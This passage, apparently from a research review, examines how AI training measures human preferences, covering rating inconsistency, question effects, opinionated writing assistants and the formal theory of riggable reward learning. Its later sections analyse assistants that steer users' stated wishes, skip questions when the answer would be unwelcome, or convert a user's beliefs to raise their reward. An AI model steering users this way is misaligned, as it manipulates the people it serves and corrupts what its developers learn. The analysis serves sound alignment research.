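The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people to rate 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). A language model wrote 11 versions of each of several thousand original requests, graded from harmless to clearly harmful. The researchers then selected mostly borderline requests, with at most two versions of any original.

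Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs with similar meanings and found seven. Across these pairs, a rater's two scores differed by 15 points or more in 240 of 673 comparisons (36%). That figure overstates the problem, because the researchers judged one request worse than the other in four of the seven pairs. In their appendix, they count about 106 of the large differences as correct because the rater gave the worse request the higher score.

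The better test is the three pairs that they judged equivalent:

| Subject of the two requests | Average scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

Together, 47 of the 281 comparisons (16.7%) differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave the two reactor requests 100 and 0.

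Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that raters responded to the wording instead of the underlying request. But the raters may have seen a real difference in the reactor pair, because one version mentions ignoring alarms, while the other asks how to maximise power output, which could sound more like an engineering question. Li and colleagues also designed their method to produce versions that differed in harm, so they may not have meant two versions of the same original to be equivalent.

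The app pair is stronger evidence. More than a fifth of raters changed their scores by over 30 points, yet the averages were almost the same, so the increases and decreases must have roughly cancelled out. This instability would do little harm to a system that learns the average of 90 people's ratings, but it would matter to one that learns what each person considers harmful. Still, individual ratings aren't just noise, because Li and colleagues found that safety models predicted people's ratings significantly better when they adapted to each person.

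In the four pairs where one request seemed worse, 31 of 392 comparisons (8%) reversed the expected order by more than 15 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues treat such reversals as non-attitudes but acknowledge that the rater may have misunderstood the scale. A single researcher decided which request in each pair was worse.

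### Whether consistent raters are just stricter

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency changes which requests count as harmful. With so few reworded pairs, they needed a different measure of consistency, so they had three language models sort the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They kept only the labels on which all three agreed and the themes in which a rater had scored at least five requests. For each rater and theme, they calculated

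inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of the same number of that rater's scores picked at random

Variance measures how widely scores are spread. A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores for privacy requests, for example, vary as much as a random selection of their scores. A ratio near 0 means the rater gives all privacy requests similar scores.

Raters with below-average ratios scored requests a mean of 13 points higher than the others did, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive. They then simulated small rating projects by repeatedly drawing five raters and labelling a request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. According to their abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters changes the label of 18.6%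 of requests.

The effect is smaller in the appendix. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed 17 of the 150 labels (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed 11 labels. The two add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure probably combines them. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many labels would change if they kept a random half. Most of the requests were borderline, so some labels would change whichever raters they removed.

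A bigger concern is that strict raters may look consistent because they score nearly everything as very harmful. The ratio partly deals with this by comparing each rater's variance within themes with their own overall variance. For someone who scatters every score between 90 and 100, both are small, so the ratio is about 1.

The ratio can still favour strict raters, however. Imagine ten requests, five about fraud and five about other things, and two raters who agree exactly on how serious each one is:

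| | Fraud requests | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 5, 10, 15, 30, 40 |
| Strict rater (100 for anything above 25, otherwise 0) | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 |
| Lenient rater (100 for anything above 55, otherwise 0) | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Both raters apply their rule perfectly. But the strict rater's fraud scores don't vary, so their ratio is 0, while the lenient rater's ratio is about 1.7. By this measure, the lenient rater counts as unstable for distinguishing mild from serious fraud requests, although Li and colleagues deliberately included requests at different levels of harm.

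The appendices don't rule this out. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, psychological and behavioural traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, but they don't report an analysis that separates consistency from how harmful a rater finds requests in general. Some of the correlation may be real, since a careless rater could give dangerous requests low scores. But a company that used this ratio to remove unreliable raters might mostly remove lenient ones, and its chatbot would then learn to refuse more requests.

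### Inattention, cost and averaging

Ghafouri and colleagues also respond to the objection that errors average out over many raters. They argue that averaging won't remove errors that tend in the same direction. Their main evidence is the link between inconsistency and permissiveness, which the ratio may exaggerate. The reactor pair would be better evidence if the two requests are equivalent, because their average scores still differed by 15 points with 91 raters.

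Another objection is that raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, but they present no analysis to support this. A developer who only has the scores can't tell a careless click on "Hello" from a non-attitude. The difference matters because better pay or a slower task can reduce carelessness but can't give someone an opinion.

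They respond to the objection that testing is too expensive by noting that a developer could repeat 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 500 extra ratings at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which would identify only the least consistent raters. A rater who matches their earlier answer on 14 of 20 repeats could plausibly have a true consistency rate of about 50% to 90%.

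They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in real training data, or whether filtering and weighting ratings would produce better reward models. They also accept that human preferences may matter less as training relies more on answers that a program can check, but they point out that safety training and personalisation still depend on those preferences.

### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm assumes

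A developer could change how people answer instead of removing answers that don't fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with a simple driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. A vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its goal. The researchers taught people these rewards and then asked which of two short paths they preferred.

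Learning algorithms can make different assumptions about how people compare paths. Under the partial return model, people prefer the path that earns more points during the clip. Under the regret model, they prefer the path with the better decisions, even if the benefits come after the clip ends. Suppose the goal is six moves away and each clip shows three moves. One path heads straight for the goal and earns −3. The other picks up two coins and earns −1, but finishes nine moves from the goal. The coin path is better by 2 points under partial return. Including the moves after the clip, the direct path can earn 50 − 6 = 44 in total and the coin path only −1 + 50 − 9 = 40, so the direct path is better by 4 under the regret model.

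Using the same kind of formula as Bradley-Terry, the partial return model predicts that 88% of people will choose the coins, while the regret model predicts that 98% will choose the direct path. An algorithm that assumes the wrong model will learn the wrong rewards, even from people who know exactly what they want.

The researchers tried three ways of bringing people's answers closer to a chosen model:

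- **Showing the number.** They displayed each path's partial return or regret without telling people to use it. Answers moved significantly closer to the model that used that number.
- **Training.** They taught people to calculate one of the numbers and let them practise with feedback. Answers again moved closer to the chosen model, with ten people in each group.
- **Changing the question.** They replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with wording that suggested one of the models. This helped significantly only for some models and settings.

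Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that these methods change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences. This is plausible in the game, because everyone had learned the same point values beforehand. They could also check the results by testing whether an algorithm trained on the answers would play well by the real rules.

Answers that agreed more closely with the model didn't always lead to better play. Algorithms that learned from people trained on regret reached near-optimal play more often than those that learned from untrained people. Answers from people trained on partial return fitted that model better, but the algorithms that learned from them still played comparatively poorly. In a follow-up, people learned a model in the driving game and then judged paths in a different game with different rewards. The partial return training carried over, but the regret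 training didn't, perhaps because it was tiring.

So the interventions can improve measurement when they make clear which question people should answer. Someone asked to judge a path may reasonably wonder whether to consider only the clip or also what comes next, and clear instructions tell them which. Such instructions could also help chatbot raters who are unsure whether "helpful" means informative or comforting.

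The risk is greater when the instructions also suggest the answer. Harm ratings have no agreed point values to teach. If a company trained raters until they all scored the reactor requests alike, their agreement alone wouldn't show whether it had clarified their judgments or taught them its own, as in the noise auctions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it the behaviour they thought it should have.

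## Assistants that interview a user before acting

Experimenters give people a false answer in swap trials, and they taught people how to answer in the driving-game experiments. An assistant that interviews its user does neither, so the most relevant evidence is about whether a question alone changes what people later do. Market researchers encountered this problem early because they ask people about things they haven't bought yet.

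Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993), in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior*, compared households that had answered a question about their plans to buy a car or a personal computer with households that hadn't. Among more than 40,000 participants, those who answered the question bought cars at a rate more than 35% higher over the next six months. That increase would raise a rate of 3 buyers in 100 to about 4. Repeating the question made people with little intention of buying even less likely to buy. Both effects were weaker among people who already had experience with the product.

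In a later study of car purchases, *The Effect of Measuring Intent on Brand-Level Purchase Behavior* (1996), Fitzsimons and Morwitz found that car owners were more likely to buy their current brand again if someone had asked about their plans. The question also brought owners' purchases closer to their opinions of the brands, but it led first-time buyers towards brands with large market shares. Perhaps it reminded owners of a preference they already had, while first-time buyers had none and thought of the most familiar names. If so, the same question can reveal a preference in one person and help to construct one in another.

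These comparisons are reliable only if the people asked are chosen at random. Companies often survey recent customers, who choose whether to reply, so those who answer also differ from those who don't in other ways. An assistant that asks questions only when a request is unclear would create the same problem for anyone studying its records.

### How much a question changes behaviour

Asking people whether they will do something can change whether they do it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 tests with about 55,000 people and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. The smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that small studies without an effect had gone unpublished. A correction that estimates the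 missing studies from the lopsided pattern of results added 18 of them and lowered the average to 0.15.

Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, considered only randomised trials about health, with about 104,000 people, and found a smaller effect. In the six trials whose researchers had published their plans in advance, there was no sign of any effect. The last column of the table converts each effect into percentages, using a standard formula, for an action that 20% of people would take without being asked:

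| Evidence | Effect, in standard deviations (95% interval) | People who would act after the question |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, all 116 tests | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.30) | 28% |
| Wood and colleagues, corrected for missing studies | 0.15 (0.08 to 0.21) | 25% |
| Miles and colleagues, 43 health trials | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.09) | 22% |
| Miles and colleagues, six trials planned in public | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 19% |

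The six trials deserve the most weight, but they tested something narrower than an interview. The largest, with 39,538 people, sent everyone a letter about bowel cancer screening and added a questionnaire to half of the letters. The comparison group therefore got a reminder too, and some people who were sent the questionnaire may never have filled it in. Only seven of the health trials used interviews. Their average effect was 0.02, but with fewer than 2,000 people, the true effect could be anywhere from −0.07 to 0.10.

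Three members of the team behind the health review had already argued, in a commentary on Wood's results (Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta, 2016), that the case for using such questions in public health was limited. That seems right for public health, but it doesn't settle the matter for assistants, because Wood and colleagues found larger effects on consumer choices (0.34) than on most other behaviour. Effects were also larger in laboratories (0.38) than in the field (0.17), and smaller the longer researchers waited before measuring. Questions about intentions alone, which are closer to "Which draft do you want?", had an effect of 0.12, which could be zero, while questions that asked people to predict what they would do had an effect of 0.29.

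An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Some of the studies that Wood's team reviewed found that a question made people less likely to do something they disliked. Most of this research measures whether people do something at all, not which of two options they prefer, so it provides little evidence about whether a user will come to like short emails.

On this evidence, one neutral question probably changes people's later behaviour a little or not at all, so the effect is hard to measure. The developer of the email assistant would need about 700 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, and about 4,400 to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.06.

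### A language model that chooses the questions

Unlike a fixed survey, a language model can base each question on the user's previous answers. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-4 in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They gave it a description of the task and the conversation so far, and told it to write the question that would reveal the most new information. One version asked open questions, another asked yes-or-no questions, and a third made up cases for the user to judge.

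The 388 participants had five minutes to express their preferences about which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like email addresses. Each participant was given one of these subjects. Some answered GPT-4's questions, while others labelled existing examples or wrote a paragraph about what they wanted. Everyone then said yes or no to a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used each person's earlier responses to estimate the probability of a yes. If it estimated 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no.

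GPT-4 made better predictions after the interviews than with no information about the user. In most comparisons, the interviews also led to better predictions than the written paragraphs did, though the difference was not statistically significant on the moral questions. People who wrote paragraphs tended to overestimate how much they had covered. For articles, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the new cases and 3.9 afterwards. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu".

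Participants also rated how much the questions raised issues they hadn't considered. Interviews about stolen bread and email addresses did this more than interviews about articles, probably because the first two subjects have trickier cases.

The ".edu" example looks like discovery. The person presumably knew such addresses existed and forgot to mention them, and any reminder would have led to the same answer. The moral questions are less clear. GPT-4 asked one participant about stealing bread from a large corporation that wouldn't notice the loss. The participant accepted stealing to feed a family but not to get back at the company. Perhaps this person had always distinguished need from revenge. Or perhaps the word "corporation" brought revenge to mind, and a question about a struggling bakery would have produced a rule about harm to shopkeepers. Either way, the participant could truthfully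 say the question had raised something new, so the novelty ratings can't separate discovery from construction.

The way Li and colleagues measured success can't distinguish learning a user's preferences from changing them. They represent the preferences as a function f, which gives the user's answer to any case, and look for questions that let a model approximate f with little effort from the user. Their formula doesn't allow the questions to change f. Suppose an interview lets the model correctly predict six of the ten answers that a user would have given without it. If the interview also leads the user to adopt a rule, and the rule changes two of the other answers to match the predictions, the model will score eight out of ten. It will seem to have learned more about what the user wanted, and a system rewarded for accurate predictions would also be rewarded for causing such changes.

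Li and colleagues looked for such changes by comparing, for each new case, the share of people who said yes after an interview with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph. They saw no systematic difference. But the paragraph writers had also just spent up to five minutes working out their preferences, so the experiment had no comparison group that hadn't been asked. Only about 30 people wrote paragraphs on each subject, which leaves a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points in their share for any one case. Changes in opposite directions would also cancel out, as they did for the raters who judged the two requests about finding security weaknesses in an app. Participants could also look back at the interview while they judged the new cases. The researchers told them to ignore it if it didn't match their intuition, but couldn't check whether they did.

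### Comparing people who were never asked

Studies of AI interviewers have mostly measured the quality of the interview. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) judges voice interviewers by how well they recognise speech, record answers and follow up on them. In *Can AI interview?* (2026), Rogers and Carlsen randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview with either a person or a small AI model. The model asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text from each student. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compared five AI interviewers on 450 people, who talked for up to 30 minutes about subjects such as obesity or Asian American politics. Everyone in these two experiments was interviewed, so neither can show whether an interview changes people's views.

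In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the other half straight away. Each person made three decisions, and in two of them the assistant's answer broke a requirement that was still on the screen. For example, a user who wanted to install the lock personally would get a plan that allowed this but delivered the lock in two weeks, when it had to be in place within one.

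| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, though they didn't report more trust in the assistant. They were also more likely to miss a mistake in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of answers with such mistakes, compared with 43% when the mistake was in a part it hadn't asked about.

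Some of the extra acceptance may reflect better recommendations rather than the effect of being asked, because the assistant used people's replies to choose what to recommend, while the unasked group got a random choice between the acceptable alternatives. Better recommendations could also explain part of the gap between the two kinds of mistake, because only the parts people had answered questions about matched their stated preferences. A third group that was asked the same questions but had its replies ignored would have separated the two causes. The experiment also measured how closely people checked the answers, not whether their preferences had changed. For the email assistant, the experiment suggests that a user who has just answered a question may look less carefully at the email that follows.

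### Assistants with opinions of their own

Neutral questions and slanted suggestions can both bring considerations to mind, but there is stronger evidence that suggestions change opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggested text from GPT-3, an older language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad.

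People whose assistant favoured one side were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for that side. Convenience explains only part of this, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the effect was smaller but still present among those who spent four to six minutes on the post.

In a survey after the writing task, 45% of participants whose assistant favoured social media called it good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. Only 10% of participants who agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, found its suggestions unbalanced.

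Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end of the task to ask people what they had thought beforehand, because stating an opinion at the start might have committed them to it. These recollections differed between the groups by 0.14 standard deviations. People who had changed their minds may therefore have partly forgotten their earlier view, which would make it harder for them to notice a wrong record of it.

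Participants took the survey in the same session, so the experiment can't show how long the shift lasted. Because every participant wrote a post, the experiment measures the effect of the slant, not of being asked to write.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) examined how this influence works and found that people using an opinionated assistant stop searching their memory for ideas and instead evaluate and elaborate on the ones the assistant offers. This resembles preference construction, except that the assistant supplies the considerations. Readers may be misled as well, since *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that AI help distorts how they see the writer. For example, someone who receives a curt email from the assistant's user may think the user is being curt when the tone came from the assistant.

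### From two drafts to a settled preference

These findings can be combined with the earlier experiments to trace how the email assistant might create the preference it records. Nobody has tested the whole sequence:

| Step | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant offers a short draft and a warm one, and the user compares them instead of thinking how they would have written | Experiments with writing assistants | Supported for suggested text, inferred for a pair of drafts |
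| The user picks the short draft and likes short emails slightly more as a result | Experiments on how choosing changes preferences | Supported for other choices, inferred for emails |
| The assistant stores "prefers short, direct emails" | None | Inferred |
| Months later, it presents the note as settled and the user accepts it | Altered surveys and Wu's swapped responses | Supported for single answers, inferred for an assistant's summary |
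| The user defends the note and moves towards it | Altered political answers, a week later | Supported for political opinions, though giving reasons may add little |
| The user's next choices fit the note, and the assistant counts them as confirmation | None | Inferred |

The third step is the least studied. In a swap trial, the record of the person's choice is false, whereas the assistant records the click correctly but summarizes it too broadly. A half-true statement may be harder to reject than a reversed one, but the choice blindness experiments didn't test this. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) warns that AI interviewers may misunderstand answers or leave relevant details out of their summaries. In the email example, the summary leaves out that the user was turning down an invitation.

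Researchers have begun to show people what a chatbot has inferred about them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), 18 regular ChatGPT users evaluated personal inferences drawn from their own conversations. They were asked how they felt about the inferences and who should have access to them. The study did not test whether they would object to planted false inferences.

The experiments on Swedish students' political opinions give a rough idea of how often the later steps might succeed. At the students' rates, if the assistant showed a wrong note to 100 users, about 22 would accept it and still agree with it a week later, though 6 to 9 of them would probably have changed their minds anyway. The rates may be quite different for emails, which people write every day.

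A user might also come to prefer short emails by getting used to them. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a study in which people chose between a human and an AI chat partner, and some got the one they hadn't chosen. Those who chose the AI and got it rated the conversation best, although the AI was no more empathetic towards them than towards people who had wanted a human. The study also reports that talking to the AI shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. If the same is true of emails, eight months of short ones could change what the user likes without anyone presenting or defending a note.

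There seems to be no published choice blindness experiment in which an assistant reverses a user's stated preference during a conversation to see whether the user objects. Wu comes closest, but the human participants saw the swapped responses on a rating page, and the conversations in that study tested language models. Such an experiment looks feasible, since Wu told all 50 participants about the deception afterwards and none asked to withdraw their data. Users might catch the swap more easily in a real conversation because they could scroll up to check what they had said, unless the assistant waited for a later session, as the email assistant does. The experiment would also need a group of users whom the assistant never asked, to separate the effect of the false summary from the effect of the question.

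## An agent that learns its goal from answers it can influence

If developers reward an assistant for satisfying its users, it may gain by steering what they say they want, because some wishes are easier to satisfy than others. Whether it can gain this way depends on how it learns its goal. Several groups have analyzed this mathematically, usually for simplified agents that know exactly how their actions affect the answers they will get.

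### A goal that never changes

In the best-known model of an agent that learns its goal from a person, the agent cannot change what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot, now called an assistance game. The human knows a number, θ (theta), that determines how much each outcome is worth, while the robot knows only how likely each value of θ is. Both receive the same reward, calculated from θ, so the robot does well only by giving the human what they want.

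In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items, in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects people to act this way learns only that θ is above 0.5. If it began with all values equally likely, its best guess is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, and the robot takes this as a sign of near-indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's items are then worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

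The human's first move is in effect an answer, and a good player adapts it to the robot. But θ, which represents what the human wants, is set before the game starts, and nothing the robot does can change it, though a clumsy exchange can leave the robot ignorant of it.

Newer versions keep most of these assumptions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) increases the number of possible goals from around ten in earlier work to about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) assumes that the human knows the objective and the robot doesn't. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the human's private state can differ between rounds, but the human still has it and the assistant still has to find it out.

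### Two wordings of one question

Suppose the email assistant earns 10 points when a user wants short emails and gets them. It earns only 4 when a user wants warm emails and gets them, because warm emails are harder to write well. It earns nothing for sending the wrong kind.

In the first case, preferences are fixed. Forty percent of users have always wanted short emails, the rest have always wanted warm ones, and everyone misreports their preference 30% of the time, whatever the wording. If the assistant doesn't ask, its best policy is to send everyone short emails, which earns 0.4 × 10 = 4 points per user on average. If it asks and follows the answer, it earns 0.4 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 4 = 4.48, so asking helps despite the errors. A clearer question that cut the error rate to 10% would raise the average to 5.76.

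The assistant can't use the question to make short emails a more likely goal. A user who answers "short" has a 61% chance of wanting short emails, and a user who answers "warm" has a 22% chance. Since 46% of users answer "short" and 54% answer "warm", the assistant's average estimate after asking is still 40%.

Now suppose that users have no settled view and construct one when asked. "Which do you prefer?" leads 70% of them to say short, and "Which would you rather receive?" leads only 30% to say so. The assistant takes whatever a user says as its goal and always delivers it. Its average earnings are then:

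- First wording: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2
- Second wording: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8

The assistant picks the first wording, which makes more users say they want short emails. It had both percentages before it asked, so it hasn't learned from the answers that users want short emails.

The agent would do this even if the first wording annoyed every user and lowered its score by one point whatever they answered. The first wording would then earn 7.2, still more than 5.8, although the second wording would score one point higher under either goal.

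Part of the problem is the rule that the answer is the goal. If people had fixed preferences and the 70% and 30% came from two slanted questions, an assistant that knew about the slants could correct for them and would gain nothing from slanting the question.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) make this distinction precise in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible goal, given everything the agent has done and observed. A goal is a way of scoring outcomes, so averaging the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities, gives an expected goal. For the email assistant, the expected goal is 70% "short" and 30% "warm" with the first wording, and the reverse with the second.

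A learning process is unriggable if the expected goal is the same whatever the agent does. It is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't change, so that the agent only learns from its observations which world it is in. The assistant's learning is uninfluenceable in the fixed-preference version and riggable in the version with two wordings.

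Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a program about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white with the goal of a white win, or black with the goal of a black win. Before the toss, the program can swap the two goals without swapping the colours. Each goal has a 50% chance whether or not the program swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the program can achieve its goal by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

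They also prove a partial converse. Adding enough possible worlds can turn any unriggable process into an uninfluenceable one with the same expected goal, and therefore the same best behaviour. Because the best behaviour stays the same, the chess program would still lose on purpose after the conversion. The theorem shows that the two conditions are nearly equivalent mathematically, but it doesn't show that an unriggable process learns what its designers intended.

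To see how agents behave under each kind of process, the researchers simulated a child who chooses a career by asking a parent. The child moves on a small grid. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lies one square up, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, lies one square down. The father stands one square to the left and the mother two squares to the right, and every move costs 0.1. The first parent the child asks determines the goal. If the child asks neither, the goal is half banker and half doctor.

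Armstrong and colleagues took the mother's answer as the correct goal, and compared the child with a second agent whose goal is whatever the mother would say:

| What the parents would say | Learning process | What the child learns to do | Score it expects | Score by the mother's answer | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with banker and doctor equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
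| Banker or doctor, each independently at 50% | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father, because he is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Mother banker, father doctor | Riggable | Walks to the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Riggable | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

In the third row, the child already knows the answer but walks over to hear it, because banking becomes its goal only when it hears the answer. In the last row, it avoids asking because it knows what it would hear. An assistant that can predict an unwelcome answer may therefore do best by not asking, and a developer who reviewed only the questions it asked would miss the omission.

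Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If an agent's goal is whatever somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the goal itself. If its goal is instead what somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on, writing in the envelope gains it nothing. For the email assistant, the goal could be the answer a user would have given to the second wording. Asking the question in the first wording would then be useful only as a clue to that answer.

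This removes the motive to steer, but somebody still has to choose the reference wording. If 70% of users choose one kind of email under the first wording and 30% choose it under the second, at least 40 in every 100 users would get a different kind of email depending on which wording was chosen. Accuracy is a reason to prefer one wording if users have a fixed preference, but it gives no reason to choose either if the preference is constructed.

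The paper's conclusion also acknowledges that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer has to decide a great deal in advance. That conflicts with the practical advice to make an assistant's notes easy to correct.

### People whose preferences change

In the career example, neither parent changes their mind, and the child only chooses whom to ask. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the person changes too in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), an action can alter both the world and the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own way of scoring actions, including those taken while the person is in another state, so two versions of the same person can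 disagree about an action.

In one example, an AI system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them once turns him into a believer, who scores them at 100 and doing nothing at −100. Suppose the system maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each moment. Three steps of doing nothing total 30, while three steps of conspiracy theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over any period of three steps or more, the system gets the highest total by converting him.

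There is no obvious limit to how extreme the two scores could become. If Bob's natural score were made more negative than −100 because he really loathes the idea, or made to grow with the time he would spend as a believer, the believer could raise his own score in reply.

Adding up scores from different versions of a person can lead a system to choose something every version rejects. Suppose the natural version scores doing nothing at 5 per step and influence at 0, while the influenced version scores them at 25 and 20. Both prefer the system to do nothing. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, but influencing the person for nine steps and then doing nothing earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, only because the influenced version uses bigger numbers.

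Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose scores count. Two more of their examples appear in the table. In one, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. In the other, a website's reader enjoys clickbait at first but later stops trusting the recommendations.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts Bob |
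| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Keeps Bob a believer if he starts as one, and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | Permits only inaction in most of the examples |
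| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Somebody has to choose, and it may still push the person away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which allows a policy only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as inaction. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. It works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. All of Taylor's possible versions agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. Bob's natural version and his believer version agree on nothing, so the system has to leave him alone.

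No formula could settle all such cases, because two situations can be mathematically identical and still call for different answers. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is lying on the couch scrolling through bad news. She doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges and wants them even for times when she is tired. Her scores and the effects of the actions are the same as in Bob's case, so any rule based only on the numbers must treat the two alike. Yet many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

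Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward to recommender systems that maximise clicks, and final reward to RLHF, because raters judge a response after reading it. On this view, a chatbot that flatters raters improves its score by changing the people who rate it. The comparison is loose, and they also list RLHF for chatbots under myopic reward. They acknowledge that their examples are simple and that their model assumes complete knowledge of people's preferences and how they change. The examples can show that an objective fails in some cases, but not how often it would fail with real users.

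### How far ahead the agent looks

Shortening the period over which an agent adds up its rewards can remove its incentive to influence people when influence takes time to increase those rewards. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases with two versions of a person and a one-way change between them, a long enough period always makes influence worthwhile if the changed person yields a higher average reward. But a shorter period can also hide the downsides of influence, as with clickbait, which brings an immediate reward but drives the reader away later.

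A system that looks only one step ahead may also be less short-sighted than it seems. Carroll and colleagues describe a video recommender that picks each video to maximize the total viewing time it predicts for the session, and that developers repeatedly retrain on the results of its own picks. If its predictions are accurate enough, they show, this retraining produces the same policy as long-term planning would. An email assistant that developers retrain every month on which users kept their subscriptions could start optimizing for the long term in the same way.

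### Keeping up with a changing user

Recent work on personal assistants mostly treats changes in users' preferences as independent of the assistant. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether assistants keep up when life events change what people like. To make the test realistic, the researchers collected 83,024 ratings from people over time and 960 reports of whether a planned event had happened. About 17.5% of events changed people's preferences, defined as a shift of at least three points in two to five of six ratings. Some of these shifts may only reflect people's ordinary inconsistency when they rate the same thing twice.

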